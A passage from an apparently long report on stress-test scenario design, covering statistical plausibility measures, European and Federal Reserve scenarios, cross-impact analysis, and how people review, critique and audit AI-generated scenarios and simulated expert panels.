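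A reverse stress test starts from a given loss and finds the most plausible scenario that would produce it. For a loss of 20, the nearest scenario is about (5.4, +1.9), at distance 2.8. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) applies this method to breaches of a bank's capital limit and adds a set of nearby scenarios to the nearest one. Including the others seems wise, since a committee shown only one scenario may prepare only for that one.

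### The number people still have to argue about

Everything so far depends on the correlation of 0.5. A committee member could reasonably object that central banks often cut rates in a recession. If the correlation were −0.5, the results would be very different.

| Correlation | Distance of (4, +1) | Distance of (4, −1) | Worst loss within distance 2 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.00 | 3.06 | 14.4 | near (3.9, +1.4) |
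| −0.5 | 3.06 | 2.00 | 10.6 | near (3.8, −0.4) |

The two scenarios swap places, and the worst loss falls by more than a quarter. More data won't necessarily settle the matter, because both patterns are real. Central banks tend to cut rates when spending collapses, but they may raise them when an energy shock pushes up prices while the economy shrinks. The estimate depends on how many recessions of each type fall within the years the analyst picked, so the committee has to decide which type it is worried about.

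The correlations can be stressed too. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) treats the parameters behind the correlations as uncertain and searches for the most damaging set within a given Mahalanobis distance. Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to assume in those parameters.

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) acknowledges that replacing improvisation with a fitted statistical model doesn't by itself make the scenarios severe and plausible. Its method assumes that a large loss has occurred and looks for the combinations of events most likely to have caused it. The result still depends on how the model describes extreme events, which have the least data.

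People also have to choose the distance limit. Raising it from 2 to 3 increases the worst loss in the example from 14.4 to 21.6. The bank can't determine the right limit from statistics, so the choice reflects how much risk it is willing to take.

### How severe are Europe's official scenarios?

In November 2025, the European Central Bank published *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines severity as the size of the stress compared with a reference, such as a past crisis, and plausibility as the likelihood of an extreme event. It applies several measures to the adverse scenarios that the European Banking Authority used in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025.

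The backward-looking measure compares a scenario with past downturns. A variable scores 0 if its worst value in the scenario matches the average for mild downturns, and 100 if it matches the most severe downturn. By this measure, the scenarios became harsher over time, and those for 2023 and 2025 were the harshest.

The main forward-looking measure uses a statistical model of eight variables in each euro area country to estimate how far the model's random shocks would have to shift to turn the baseline into the adverse scenario. A score of 0.5 means no shift, and a score close to 1 means an enormous one. The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, the 2021 scenario slightly more, the 2023 scenario about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario about 0.90. The economists who devised the measure had described a scenario that scored 0.83 as unlikely but not completely implausible.

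A score of 0.9 is hard to interpret. In a model of this size, it could come from a single shock of ten standard deviations, which sounds absurd, or from shocks of about one standard deviation to all eight variables in all twelve quarters, which sounds almost ordinary. A committee should see both descriptions before it decides whether 0.9 is too much.

Figueres and colleagues also interpret the same number as a measure of both severity and implausibility, since an adverse scenario becomes less likely as it gets worse. They suggest 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a "severe, but plausible" scenario but propose no upper bound. The measure can therefore be used to flag a scenario as too mild, but people must judge when one is too extreme.

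Accounting for the economy's starting position changes the ranking. The 2023 scenario began from the high financial stress of 2022, when a deep recession was already more realistic, while the 2025 scenario began in calmer conditions. GDP in the 2025 scenario fell further into the bad tail of the range of outcomes that financial conditions implied. Adjusting for debt and other slow-building risks also made 2025 the most severe, because an economy with less debt needs larger shocks to produce the same recession.

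In *How severe are European regulatory stress test scenarios?*, a European Investment Bank working paper, Dallari and Gattini (2026) compared a decade of these scenarios with models of the risks to growth at the time. Most scenarios were worse than 90% of the outcomes the models predicted, but those for 2021 and 2023 were not. The 2023 scenario was therefore one of the two least extreme relative to the risks at the time, although it was the harshest by the ECB's measure of shifted shocks, which compares a scenario with its baseline. Calling a scenario "the most severe yet" is clear only if the comparison is stated.

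These measures don't show how much a bank will lose. Higher interest rates can hurt the economy while increasing what banks earn on loans, and a harsh scenario may do little damage to a bank that doesn't hold the affected assets.

### A consistency test for stories

A strategy scenario often has no figures to put into a covariance matrix, but cross-impact balance analysis can test such narratives. ZIRIUS, the research centre at the University of Stuttgart that developed the method, reports in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* that researchers now use it worldwide, mostly on energy, climate and sustainability.

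In cross-impact balance analysis, analysts list the factors that matter and the states each can take. They then score how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of the others, commonly from −3 to +3. According to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the scores can come from published research, expert consultation or experienced guesswork. To test a scenario, the analysts add up the support each possible state receives from the other factors. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support, with ties allowed.

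Here is an invented example with three factors. Each row shows how strongly one state supports each of the states named at the top. The opposite states (values hold, credit is easy, rates are high) get the same scores with the sign reversed.

| If this is the case | Office values fall | Credit is tight | Interest rates are low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office values fall | – | +2 | +1 |
| Office values hold | – | −2 | −1 |
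| Credit is tight | +2 | – | +1 |
| Credit is easy | −2 | – | −1 |
| Interest rates are low | −1 | −1 | – |
| Interest rates are high | +1 | +1 | – |

In an example scenario, office values fall, credit is tight and rates are low. Falling office values score +2 from tight credit and −1 from low rates, a total of +1, whereas steady values would score −1. Tight credit also scores +1, and low rates score +2. Every factor is in its best-supported state, so the scenario passes.

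If the interest rate is changed to high, the scenario fails, because falling office values and tight credit still give low rates a score of +2 and high rates a score of −2. Of the eight possible combinations, only the first scenario and its opposite pass. In the opposite scenario, office values hold, credit is easy and rates are high.

The rejected scenario closely resembles the one the validator asked for in the earlier bank example, where inflation stayed high and the central bank couldn't cut rates. It fails here because the table has no row for inflation. The analysts could add high inflation as a fourth factor that adds 3 to the score for high rates and isn't affected by the other factors. High rates would then total +1, and the scenario would pass. A failed consistency test may therefore mean either that the scenario is wrong or that the table is missing the factor that would explain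 it.

Larger versions need many judgements. Ross and Ross's table for Germany's energy transition has fifteen factors with three states each, which makes 1,890 scores and more than 14 million possible combinations. A language model supplied the scores and rated its confidence in each. The researchers then varied the scores at random, by larger amounts where confidence was low, to see which futures remained consistent. This helps with errors in the scores, but it can't reveal a factor the simulated panel left out. Ross and Ross also warn that a consistent scenario may still make an incoherent story, so a person has to read it.

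### Why one scenario is rarely enough

Testing one scenario with rising rates and another with falling rates is a practical solution to the dispute over interest rates. The Federal Reserve's main stress scenario in 2023 had interest rates falling while central banks were raising them quickly to fight inflation. One scenario couldn't have rates move in both directions, however carefully the Fed's economists had chosen the figures.

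In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) describe two ways a single scenario can mislead. It may miss the real danger and create an illusion of safety, or it may be so implausible that it raises a false alarm. They used a model of the euro area economy and about 90 banks to simulate a wide range of futures, each drawn from the estimated pattern of past shocks. They could then pick out the futures that did the most damage to the whole system or to a particular bank.

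More scenarios help only if they differ in ways that matter. In Abdelwahed and colleagues' program, two narratives count as different only if at least one of the main uncertainties ends differently, even if the events leading there differ. A bank could apply the same rule to AI-generated recessions by recording whether growth, inflation, interest rates and office values rise or fall in each. Forty drafts with the same pattern would then count as one kind of recession at different sizes, and the analyst could see which patterns nobody has tried.

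### Judgement against statistics

Many planners would object that the statistical tests rely on past data, while a scenario is meant to prepare people for something that hasn't happened yet. A bank could not have learned from office rents before 2020 how widespread working from home would affect them. A distance measure would also give a poor rating to the scenarios that planners value most, because they break with the usual pattern.

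In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument about AI that could do most economically valuable work. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. Planners choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation, and they should avoid basing plans on comfortable futures just because those seem probable.

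But expert judgement also has limits. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that a workshop usually produces only three to five narratives, and that evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning reduces tunnel vision and anchoring. Adding detail can make a story feel more likely even though it makes the story less probable. Without a common measure, a committee can't tell whether this year's scenario is harsher than last year's or just more vividly written. Dallari and Gattini therefore propose their statistical benchmark as a complement to expert judgement.

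Aikman and colleagues show how policymakers' stories and a model's probabilities can be used together. They simulate many futures, keep those that are severe enough, and from these choose the ones closest to the story policymakers have in mind. The policymakers still pick the story, but they also get the model's estimate of how likely it is.

Relying on judgement is easiest to justify when the past offers no guide, and hardest when people disagree about the size of something familiar, such as a fall in house prices. In either case, a scenario that is far from past data should be questioned, but not deleted for that reason alone. Whoever wants to keep it should be able to explain what would break the usual pattern. For example, high inflation can stop a central bank from cutting rates. An expert who proposed the scenario can often give this explanation from experience. If a language model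 wrote it, asking the model for a reason will just produce more fluent text, so a member of staff has to check the mechanism and be willing to defend it.

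## Where in the production of scenarios does review take place?

People can review a scenario before it is generated, by questioning the brief and its sources, and again after a decision has relied on it. Between these points, software can screen drafts, a second AI system can criticise them, experts can edit them and a committee can approve them. An error in the brief affects every draft, so it is easiest to fix before any are generated.

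| Point of review | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and severity | A question nobody needs answered, or a severity range with no reason behind it | Anything the model adds later | Senior managers' time |
| Sources | Invented, outdated or mismatched data | Good data put to bad use | Staff hours for each topic |
| Automatic screening | Missing figures, wrong sums, impossible values | Events that make no sense | Programming, then almost nothing |
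| AI critic | Gaps and counter-arguments | Errors it shares with the first model | Small fees, plus time to check its objections |
| Expert editing | Faulty mechanisms, errors about the local market | Drafts that nobody has time to read | Ten minutes or more per draft |
| Committee approval | Scenarios that don't bear on the decision | Whatever staff removed earlier | Scarce meeting time and expensive late changes |
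| Review after use | Scenarios that changed nothing, assumptions that have aged | Harm from a decision already taken | Good records from the start |

The evidence on people reviewing AI-generated scenarios consists mostly of accounts by those who ran the exercises, with no control groups. The evidence on AI critics and simulated experts comes from other tasks, such as picking the better of two chatbot answers or estimating the risk of a cyberattack.

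### The brief and the sources at Fazer and Unum

Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, describe an accelerated method used at Fazer, a Finnish food producer, and Unum Limited, the British arm of an American employee-benefits insurer. Two of the four authors work at these companies, so the account is first-hand but not independent.

The method starts from the "ghost scenario", the assumptions about the future that managers already hold, often without having written them down. Fazer's early strategy discussions had covered what would happen if sales volumes or margins fell sharply. Those questions concerned the company's own results and did little to broaden anyone's thinking about the outside world. The planners therefore interviewed senior managers, listed 15 shared assumptions and agreed with the management team to focus on three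 or four.

Twenty senior staff from procurement, research, finance and other departments spent two days in late March 2024 working on eight of the 15 assumptions. The scenario team used language models to explore the results and to turn workshop descriptions of 200 to 300 words into fuller narratives. A month later the team had about six futures, and dropped a few that were too similar to the others or had too little to do with the core assumptions. Outside experts reviewed the descriptions and the data behind them.

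In one scenario, measures against climate change fail and the crops that Fazer depends on suffer. The company had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, but this scenario drew attention to its suppliers. Editing a draft about falling margins would probably not have done so.

Unum started this work in January 2025 and had to give its board scenarios and a draft strategy by May. The strategy team collected the executives' assumptions through a survey and interviews and grouped them into 15 topics. It asked language models to find sources on each topic, then opened the sources itself to judge their credibility.

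A one-day workshop in February brought together staff from across the business, a public affairs consultancy and someone who had recently been an executive at a close competitor. Groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs and that it displaces workers, and mapped a chain of events that could lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040. The team merged the overlapping maps and had a language model write narratives for the ghost scenario and three alternatives. Executives reviewed the narratives in March with the help of three-minute AI-generated videos.

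At both companies, people worked out the logic of the scenarios before the model wrote the finished narratives. That work takes time, and Fazer's workshop alone used 40 person-days. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI halved the time needed for narratives and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40% at Unum, but they give no figure for the whole exercise. They also say the videos reduced misunderstanding, though a polished video could equally make a weak scenario harder to question.

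Staff at the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation also put much of their effort in early, spending about half the available time defining the purpose and mapping the organisation's surroundings before they wrote any prompts (*Instant Scenarios*, 2023). They then used seven prompts in sequence, correcting each response before sending the next prompt so that an error in the list of possible changes would not carry over into the stories. They judged the results adequate for informal internal discussion but in need of thorough review before official publication.

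Software can do part of the source check. Soleimani's program combined the seven countries' growth and inflation projections, compared the result with the International Monetary Fund's G7 figure and stopped if the two differed by more than 0.10 points. This catches a shifted column in a spreadsheet but not a mismatch between correct figures. For example, Soleimani measured growth and inflation against projections for 2027 but interest rates against their level in August 2026, and calls this the most serious unresolved problem in the study's specification. Moving the interest rate baseline by one point changed the simulated losses by about 6%.

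### Screening the batch as well as the draft

Once a programmer has written the screening rules, running them on another thousand drafts takes almost no extra work. But most rules apply to one draft at a time, and some faults appear only across a batch. Soleimani added a check that measured how widely the growth shocks were spread and gave a warning if they clustered at the mildest value the prompt allowed. A person reading the narratives one by one could easily miss this clustering, because each draft may look reasonable on its own.

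This check and the one that recomputed each model's stated changes revealed more than the pass-or-fail rules did. An organisation with little money for review should probably build checks like these before adding more limits on individual figures.

### A second AI system as critic

An analyst can ask a second model, or the same one in a new conversation, to criticise a draft. Fazer's team asked for a second opinion on each scenario, including reasons why it might be implausible. The answer arrives in seconds and may well contain an objection that nobody involved had considered.

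The risk is that the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with AI judges that had to say which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, the formula is:

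n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

The three judges supplied about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges would. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote among three judges, each 92% accurate, would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single judge.

Using a critic model from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated about as strongly across providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The leading models' errors correlated much less with those of small open-weight models (0.07), though the small models were also much less accurate.

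Even a different type of system may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models that grade work against set criteria. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one specialised model made confidently.

These tasks had answer keys or human ratings to compare against, but a hypothetical recession has neither. Nobody has measured how often a scenario writer and its AI critic make the same mistake. In the earlier bank example, a second model might well have failed to flag the assumption that the central bank cuts rates in every recession. The critic's objections are therefore safer to use than its approval, because a person can check an objection, while the lack of one may mean only that both models missed the problem.

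The bank can test its critic by planting errors in a few drafts and counting how many the critic finds. It can test human reviewers the same way. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers slipped falsified estimates into the material they gave a cybersecurity expert, who challenged three of them as incorrect. A test of one expert is weak evidence about reviewers in general, but an organisation could repeat it cheaply with its own staff.

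### Using AI to challenge a human estimate

In operational risk, one proposal is for people to supply the estimate and an AI system to look for evidence against it. The main public account is *Industrialising the challenge process*, a 2026 Risk.net interview with Patrick Naim, head of the risk-modelling firm Elseware, and Nedim Baruh, who runs operational risk measurement at JPMorganChase. The interview is sponsored content about TrustAgent, a system Elseware is developing.

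The approach needs a scenario with separate, explicit assumptions. Elseware divides a scenario into exposure (what the event could hit), occurrence (how likely a hit is) and impact (what it would cost). Suppose a bank has 20 online services, gives each a 5% chance of a long outage in a year and expects each outage to cost £4 million. The expected annual loss is 20 × 0.05 × £4 million, or £4 million. A reviewer can dispute the 5% without disputing the whole scenario, and if new evidence raises it to 8%, the expected loss becomes £6.4 million.

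Naim describes the challenge in three steps, using an attack that floods a bank's systems with traffic and disrupts services for more than four hours:

1. Experts put the probability at 5%, and a search agent looks for surveys or data that could contradict them.
2. The system compares what it found with the exact assumption. A report of hundreds of attacks on financial firms may say nothing about attacks that last over four hours.
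3. The system or a person decides whether the source supports the assumption, contradicts it or is irrelevant.

The second step is the hardest, and Naim accepts that it takes background knowledge and judgement. Someone comparing carelessly would treat every attack in the report as evidence that 5% is too low.

The main attraction of an automatic search is that it could raise objections while the experts are still settling the number. Baruh says that challenge usually comes from model validation, every year or two, long after the experts have left the workshop. Facilitators also find it awkward to challenge experts face to face. But Naim calls TrustAgent more of a research framework than a product, and the interview includes no test results, so it's unclear how many useful objections it finds or how much time staff would lose on irrelevant ones.

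### Can a simulated panel replace the experts?

Ross and Ross go further by giving most of the decisions to simulated people. In their study of Germany's energy transition, one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played the five experts who scored the factors, the ten stakeholders who selected a pathway and the three modellers who turned it into numbers. The prompts told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but every discussion had to end in a consensus.

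A separate program ran 10,000 simulations from the experts' scores. The stakeholder panel compared four of the resulting pathways on criteria such as feasibility and fairness. The stakeholders weighted the criteria differently, and the average of their weighted scores produced a ranking, which the panel discussed before choosing. The industry persona initially favoured rapid grid expansion, while the civil society persona put more weight on public acceptance and land use.

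Ross and Ross report no comparison with human experts, and no person intervened during the run, so the study shows that the procedure can run from start to finish but not that it leads to good choices. The stakeholders were also prompted to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so their choice of one is weak evidence of its merits.

An energy modeller would easily spot other weaknesses. The carbon price stays flat until 2040 and then jumps in 2045, because each factor can take only three states. The panel also didn't have to make its figures consistent with each other, for instance by matching electricity demand to the share of energy use that is electric. It reviewed the numbers for plausibility, but used the same model that had produced them.

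Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, compared simulated panels with human ones. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. They repeated three earlier studies of human experts, using panels of five personas played by one model.

One of these studies asked how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. On average, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so the GPT-5.1 panel was well within the range of human disagreement.

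The results were worse for more distant extrapolations. Asked how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, both AI panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. The humans may be wrong, but the gap is a reason for caution in scenario work, which often deals with conditions far from anything on record.

Reading the simulated experts' reasons helped correct one error in a ransomware study. The information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 if it does. The question concerned the size of the payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz found the misreading in the written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median.

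Agreement within a simulated panel is much weaker evidence than it appears. In the same ransomware study, estimates from personas played by one model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the personas read the summary. When different models played the same persona, the gap only fell from 4.8 to 4.4 points. A committee should therefore ask for the first-round estimates and a second model's answers, because the final spread understates the uncertainty.

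The original ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), had also tried simulated experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average but varied less between experts. The human estimates implied that risk rises steadily as AI systems become more capable, while the simulated ones implied that it rises unevenly and sometimes falls. A reviewer who compared the estimates one at a time could have missed this difference.

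High agreement figures from other fields should be read with the same care. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), Gemini matched the direction of a human panel's ratings on 95% of questions about insomnia, but agreeing on whether a treatment is a good idea is much easier than agreeing on how far office values would fall. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants in a risk-modelling workshop were uneasy about simulated experts because so little evidence supports them, although there was strong interest in testing them. For now, a simulated panel is better suited to preparing questions for human experts than to replacing them.

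### What the managers in Borås noticed

In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues describe a full-day workshop they ran for ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden. The company wanted to plan its future recycling system. The managers worked in two groups. Each group began with one ready-made AI-generated scenario and discussed which skills and resources the company would need more or less of if the scenario came true.

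Each group then made its own scenario by choosing one direction for each of seven themes, such as who handles most of the waste and whether energy is cheap. A facilitator turned the choices into prompts for ChatGPT while the managers listened to a presentation. The managers then assessed the drafts and revised them with the facilitators.

The managers argued over one draft because ChatGPT had presented at least one trend as good news that some managers considered bad. The published scenarios show how easily this can happen. Two of the prompts contain the same line, that producers and private entities manage most of the waste. In one of the resulting scenarios, these firms treat waste as a valuable resource and design products that are easier to recycle, while in the other, private control leads to poor coordination and inefficiency. Neither prompt included an instruction to judge private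 firms. People who know the industry can spot such a slant, which no rule about numbers would catch.

Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. Asked whether creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it, five rated their agreement 4 out of 5 and the sixth rated it 3. On average, they rated the value of using ChatGPT at 4.33 and the clarity of the method at 3.5. These results are mildly encouraging, but there was no workshop without AI for comparison, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the sense of ownership. The managers chose the trends and discussed the results, and that alone could have produced it.

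People may also be less critical of a scenario they helped create. Persson and colleagues asked which of the four scenarios best captured the possible future, and three of the six respondents picked their own. The researchers take this as a sign that there was no bias. But random choices would match a respondent's own scenario only a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with some bias, and six answers are too few to tell.

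Seeing an AI draft first can also narrow what an expert thinks of. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to documents about AI policy in India. With a model's suggestions they worked faster but tended to anchor on them, while experts without suggestions often came up with topics more closely tailored to the documents. In FutureSlam, a method described in Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum analysis explores AI-driven future planning for organisations*, participants write their own scenarios before they see an AI system's scenarios based on the same trends. This order should weaken the AI draft's influence, but it makes the workshop longer.

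### How many drafts can people read?

Reading Soleimani's 840 scenarios at ten minutes each would take one person 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. Ten minutes is probably too low an estimate, since three reviewers in *Beyond Words* (2024) spent an average of 38 minutes on a single written risk analysis. At that pace, 840 scenarios would take 532 hours.

Drafting scenarios with language models can save time but increase reviewers' work. *Human machine collaboration for strategy foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, reports on an Australian state government's pilot of language models. The pilot reduced staff hours by 60–70% and produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four, according to *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from Queensland University of Technology. The experts who validated the output therefore had twice as many scenarios to consider.

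The obvious answer is to read a sample. If a share *p* of the scenarios is flawed, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of the flawed ones is roughly (1 − *p*)³⁰:

- If 10% are flawed, 0.9³⁰ = 0.04, so the sample misses all of them 4% of the time.
- If 1% are flawed, 0.99³⁰ = 0.74, so it misses all of them 74% of the time.

Reading thirty draft scenarios takes five hours at ten minutes each. A sample of that size is enough to show that a batch is generally bad, but finding no flaws in it is almost no evidence that the batch is free of rare errors. If eight of 840 scenarios were flawed, a reviewer would have to read about 260 of them, which takes 43 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed scenario.

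The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every flaw. If 10% of the scenarios are flawed and the reader notices only half of them, the chance of finding no flaws in a sample of 30 rises from 4% to 21%.

A purely random sample is also inefficient when many scenarios come from the same prompt. Each of Soleimani's 30 prompts was meant to produce 28 scenarios, one for each combination of country and setting. If a fault in one prompt spoiled all 28 of its scenarios, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them more than a third of the time. Reading one scenario from each prompt would take the same five hours and always include one of the faulty scenarios.

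The reviewer should add the scenarios with the largest losses, because these are the most likely to affect the decision. If the reviewer finds a flaw in any draft, they need to read its whole family.

### Approval, and review after use

When a committee meets, it usually sees only a handful of scenarios. Unum's executives considered four, including the one that described their own assumptions. With so few, the committee can discuss whether each one matters to the decision and is severe enough, although some members may have reasons to prefer a mild one. It can't judge the drafts that staff discarded unless someone lists them. Changes also take more work at this stage. If the bank has already calculated its losses, it has to redo the calculation to use a new figure for office values.

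After the decision, reviewers can ask whether anyone used the scenarios. Fazer expected each of its businesses to set out the main issues it would face under every scenario. Ramirez and colleagues report that companies too easily put scenarios aside unless they are part of the existing planning process. Reviewers should also check the assumptions for which there is now evidence, such as the baseline forecast or the assumed cost of an outage.

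AI makes it easier to repeat an estimate when new evidence arrives. Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT-5.1 panel ice-sheet observations published after the original human study, and its median estimates fell by 11–28%. An organisation could use such a rerun to decide which scenarios people should look at again, instead of waiting for the annual review. It has to use the same model and prompt, though, or it won't know whether the new evidence caused the change.

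### What the audit trail must record

An audit trail for an AI-generated scenario is a record that lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct how the scenario reached its final form.

| Record | What to keep | What a later reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text, including any severity range and who chose it | Whether a figure came from the model or the brief |
| Model | Exact version, settings and date of use | Whether a software change could explain a different result |
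| Sources | Saved copies of data and documents, with dates | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Drafts | Every draft, including rejected ones and the reason for rejection | Which kinds of scenario the committee never saw |
| Criticism | Objections from people and AI systems, with the replies | Whether anyone ignored a serious problem |
| Human edits | The old text or figure, the new one, who changed it and why | Whether evidence or bargaining produced the change |
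| Approval and use | Who approved the scenario and which decision relied on it | Who is responsible, and what to revisit if an assumption fails |

Soleimani's records are a good example for the technical part. They include the model's version name, the dates of access (20–22 August 2026) and the settings sent to the provider, which can differ from those a user thought they had chosen. Soleimani also saved the headlines and economic data, and stored a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that lets a later reviewer tell if anyone has altered it.

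The Borås workshop shows why the record should include the prompt. Each group chose seven trends, but the published prompts contain eight and nine. The additional lines concern the supply of materials and the demand for recycled materials. There may be a good reason for them, but someone who had only the groups' choices and the finished scenarios would probably credit those ideas to ChatGPT.

The reasons for human edits are the easiest part of the record to lose, because software can automatically save the old and new figures but not why someone changed them. An entry such as "Office values: fall changed from 10% to 30%" is of little use a year later. The analyst should add that half the tenants leave in the scenario and name the past crisis that supports the larger fall.

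A complete record can still be too long to use, as Ross and Ross's 250,000 words of transcripts show. The bank can keep everything for auditors and give the committee a one-page list of changes, with each entry pointing to the draft, source or objection behind it.

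## How do outside parties contest an official scenario?

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, produced the scenarios for its 2026 bank stress test with conventional models and their own judgement, not a language model. The case matters because anyone can read the draft figures, the objections, the Fed's answers and the final figures, whereas a company's risk committee usually argues in private.

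The test covers 32 large banks. The Fed estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the result to help set each bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold on top of the basic minimum. The buffer is at least 2.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $500 billion of these assets, raising the buffer by one percentage point means $5 billion more capital that it can't pay out to shareholders. Banks therefore have a strong reason to want a milder scenario, and their objections need checking with that in mind.

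### How the Fed built the scenario

The main scenario gives quarterly values for 28 variables from early 2026 to early 2029. Staff started from the Fed's scenario design policy, a public statement of how those values are chosen. The 2019 version, which applied to this test, has numerical guides for only two variables. The first raises unemployment by 3 to 5 percentage points or to 10%, whichever is higher. Unemployment was 4.5%, so the guide gave 10%. The second sets a minimum fall in house prices relative to income. The Fed proposed guides for many more variables in October 2025, and the 2026 scenario already followed them.

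A small macroeconomic model then calculated GDP, household income, inflation and short-term interest rates from the unemployment path. According to the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), staff in earlier years used a similar model and adjusted its output to fit the scenario's story.

Eight banks with large trading operations also face a "global market shock", an instant change in more than 20,000 prices, interest rates and other risk factors. Staff choose the main shocks from percentiles of past data and use statistical models to fill in the rest. In 2026, inflation and interest rates fall in the recession, but the market shock has high inflation, rising rates and expensive commodities. The Fed's policy allows the two to differ because the market shock is an add-on to the recession.

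### Five comments and a reply

The Fed had never invited comments on its scenarios when a group of trade associations sued it in 2024. They argued that the scenarios and models set binding capital requirements and that the law therefore requires public comment. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Board of Governors had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

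The Federal Reserve Board published the proposed scenarios for its 2026 stress test on 24 October 2025, took comments until 1 December and received five. Six trade groups commented jointly in the Bank Policy Institute's *Request for Comment on Scenarios for the Board's 2026 Supervisory Stress Test* (2025). Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, opposed the whole exercise. The Board answered the objections variable by variable in its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes to the Proposed 2026 Stress* (2026), published with the final scenarios in February.

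### Was the scenario too severe?

The trade groups called parts of the scenario "overly severe and implausible". They objected to the BBB spread, the extra interest investors demand to lend to companies with a middling credit rating rather than to the US government. The proposed spread rose by 4.4 percentage points in three quarters, to 5.7. In their letter, the groups pointed out that the largest three-quarter rise in the Fed's own data was 3.5 points. A rise of that size would give a peak of 4.8. They also argued that the financial system carries less debt than before the 2008 crisis.

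The Board kept the peak at 5.7, replying that the quarterly average had reached 5.95 points in the crisis and that weekly figures had gone as high as 6.88. The trade groups had a stronger case about the speed of the rise. By the Board's own figures, the spread took five quarters to rise from 1.65 to 5.95 in the crisis, but in the final scenario it rises from 1.00 to 5.75 in three. The Board defended the faster rise by noting that in three past episodes, on average, about two-thirds of the increase came in a single quarter. It also said that a scenario may go beyond anything on record.

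The trade groups made a stronger case on commercial property. They asked why the Fed had proposed a 40% fall in prices, compared with 30% in the 2025 test. The Fed had justified the smaller fall in 2025 by saying that prices were already more than 10% below their peak. They were still about 11% below it at the start of the 2026 scenario, and the proposed fall in GDP was 3 percentage points smaller than the year before.

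The Board answered that each year's scenario is a separate exercise, that the tests from 2021 to 2024 used falls close to 39%, and that 2025 was the outlier. The answer shows that the figure was normal for the test, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning from 2025 no longer applied. The final fall was 39% only because the starting level of prices turned out slightly lower.

In another dispute, a commenter objected that the scenario's measure of stock market volatility fell from its peak in a straight line, whereas volatility has historically dropped quickly at first and then more slowly. The Board agreed that such a curve may fit history well, but it kept the straight line because the scenario's other variables recover that way and its economy stays weak for a long time.

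### The GDP figure that outsiders couldn't reproduce

The trade groups also ran the Fed's published model, which produced a fall in GDP of about 4.1%, compared with 4.8% in the proposed scenario. They concluded that staff had adjusted the output without explaining how, and asked the Board to disclose its adjustments and set limits on them. Their suspicion was reasonable because staff had made such adjustments in earlier years.

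The Board said that the model had produced the figure and that the public documentation was incomplete. The model calculates GDP partly from Okun's law, a rule of thumb that links higher unemployment to lower output. It also uses factors carried over from the baseline, which depend on the assumed paths of two things nobody can observe directly:

- potential GDP, which is what the economy could produce at normal capacity
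- the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate expected when the economy is neither overheating nor in a slump

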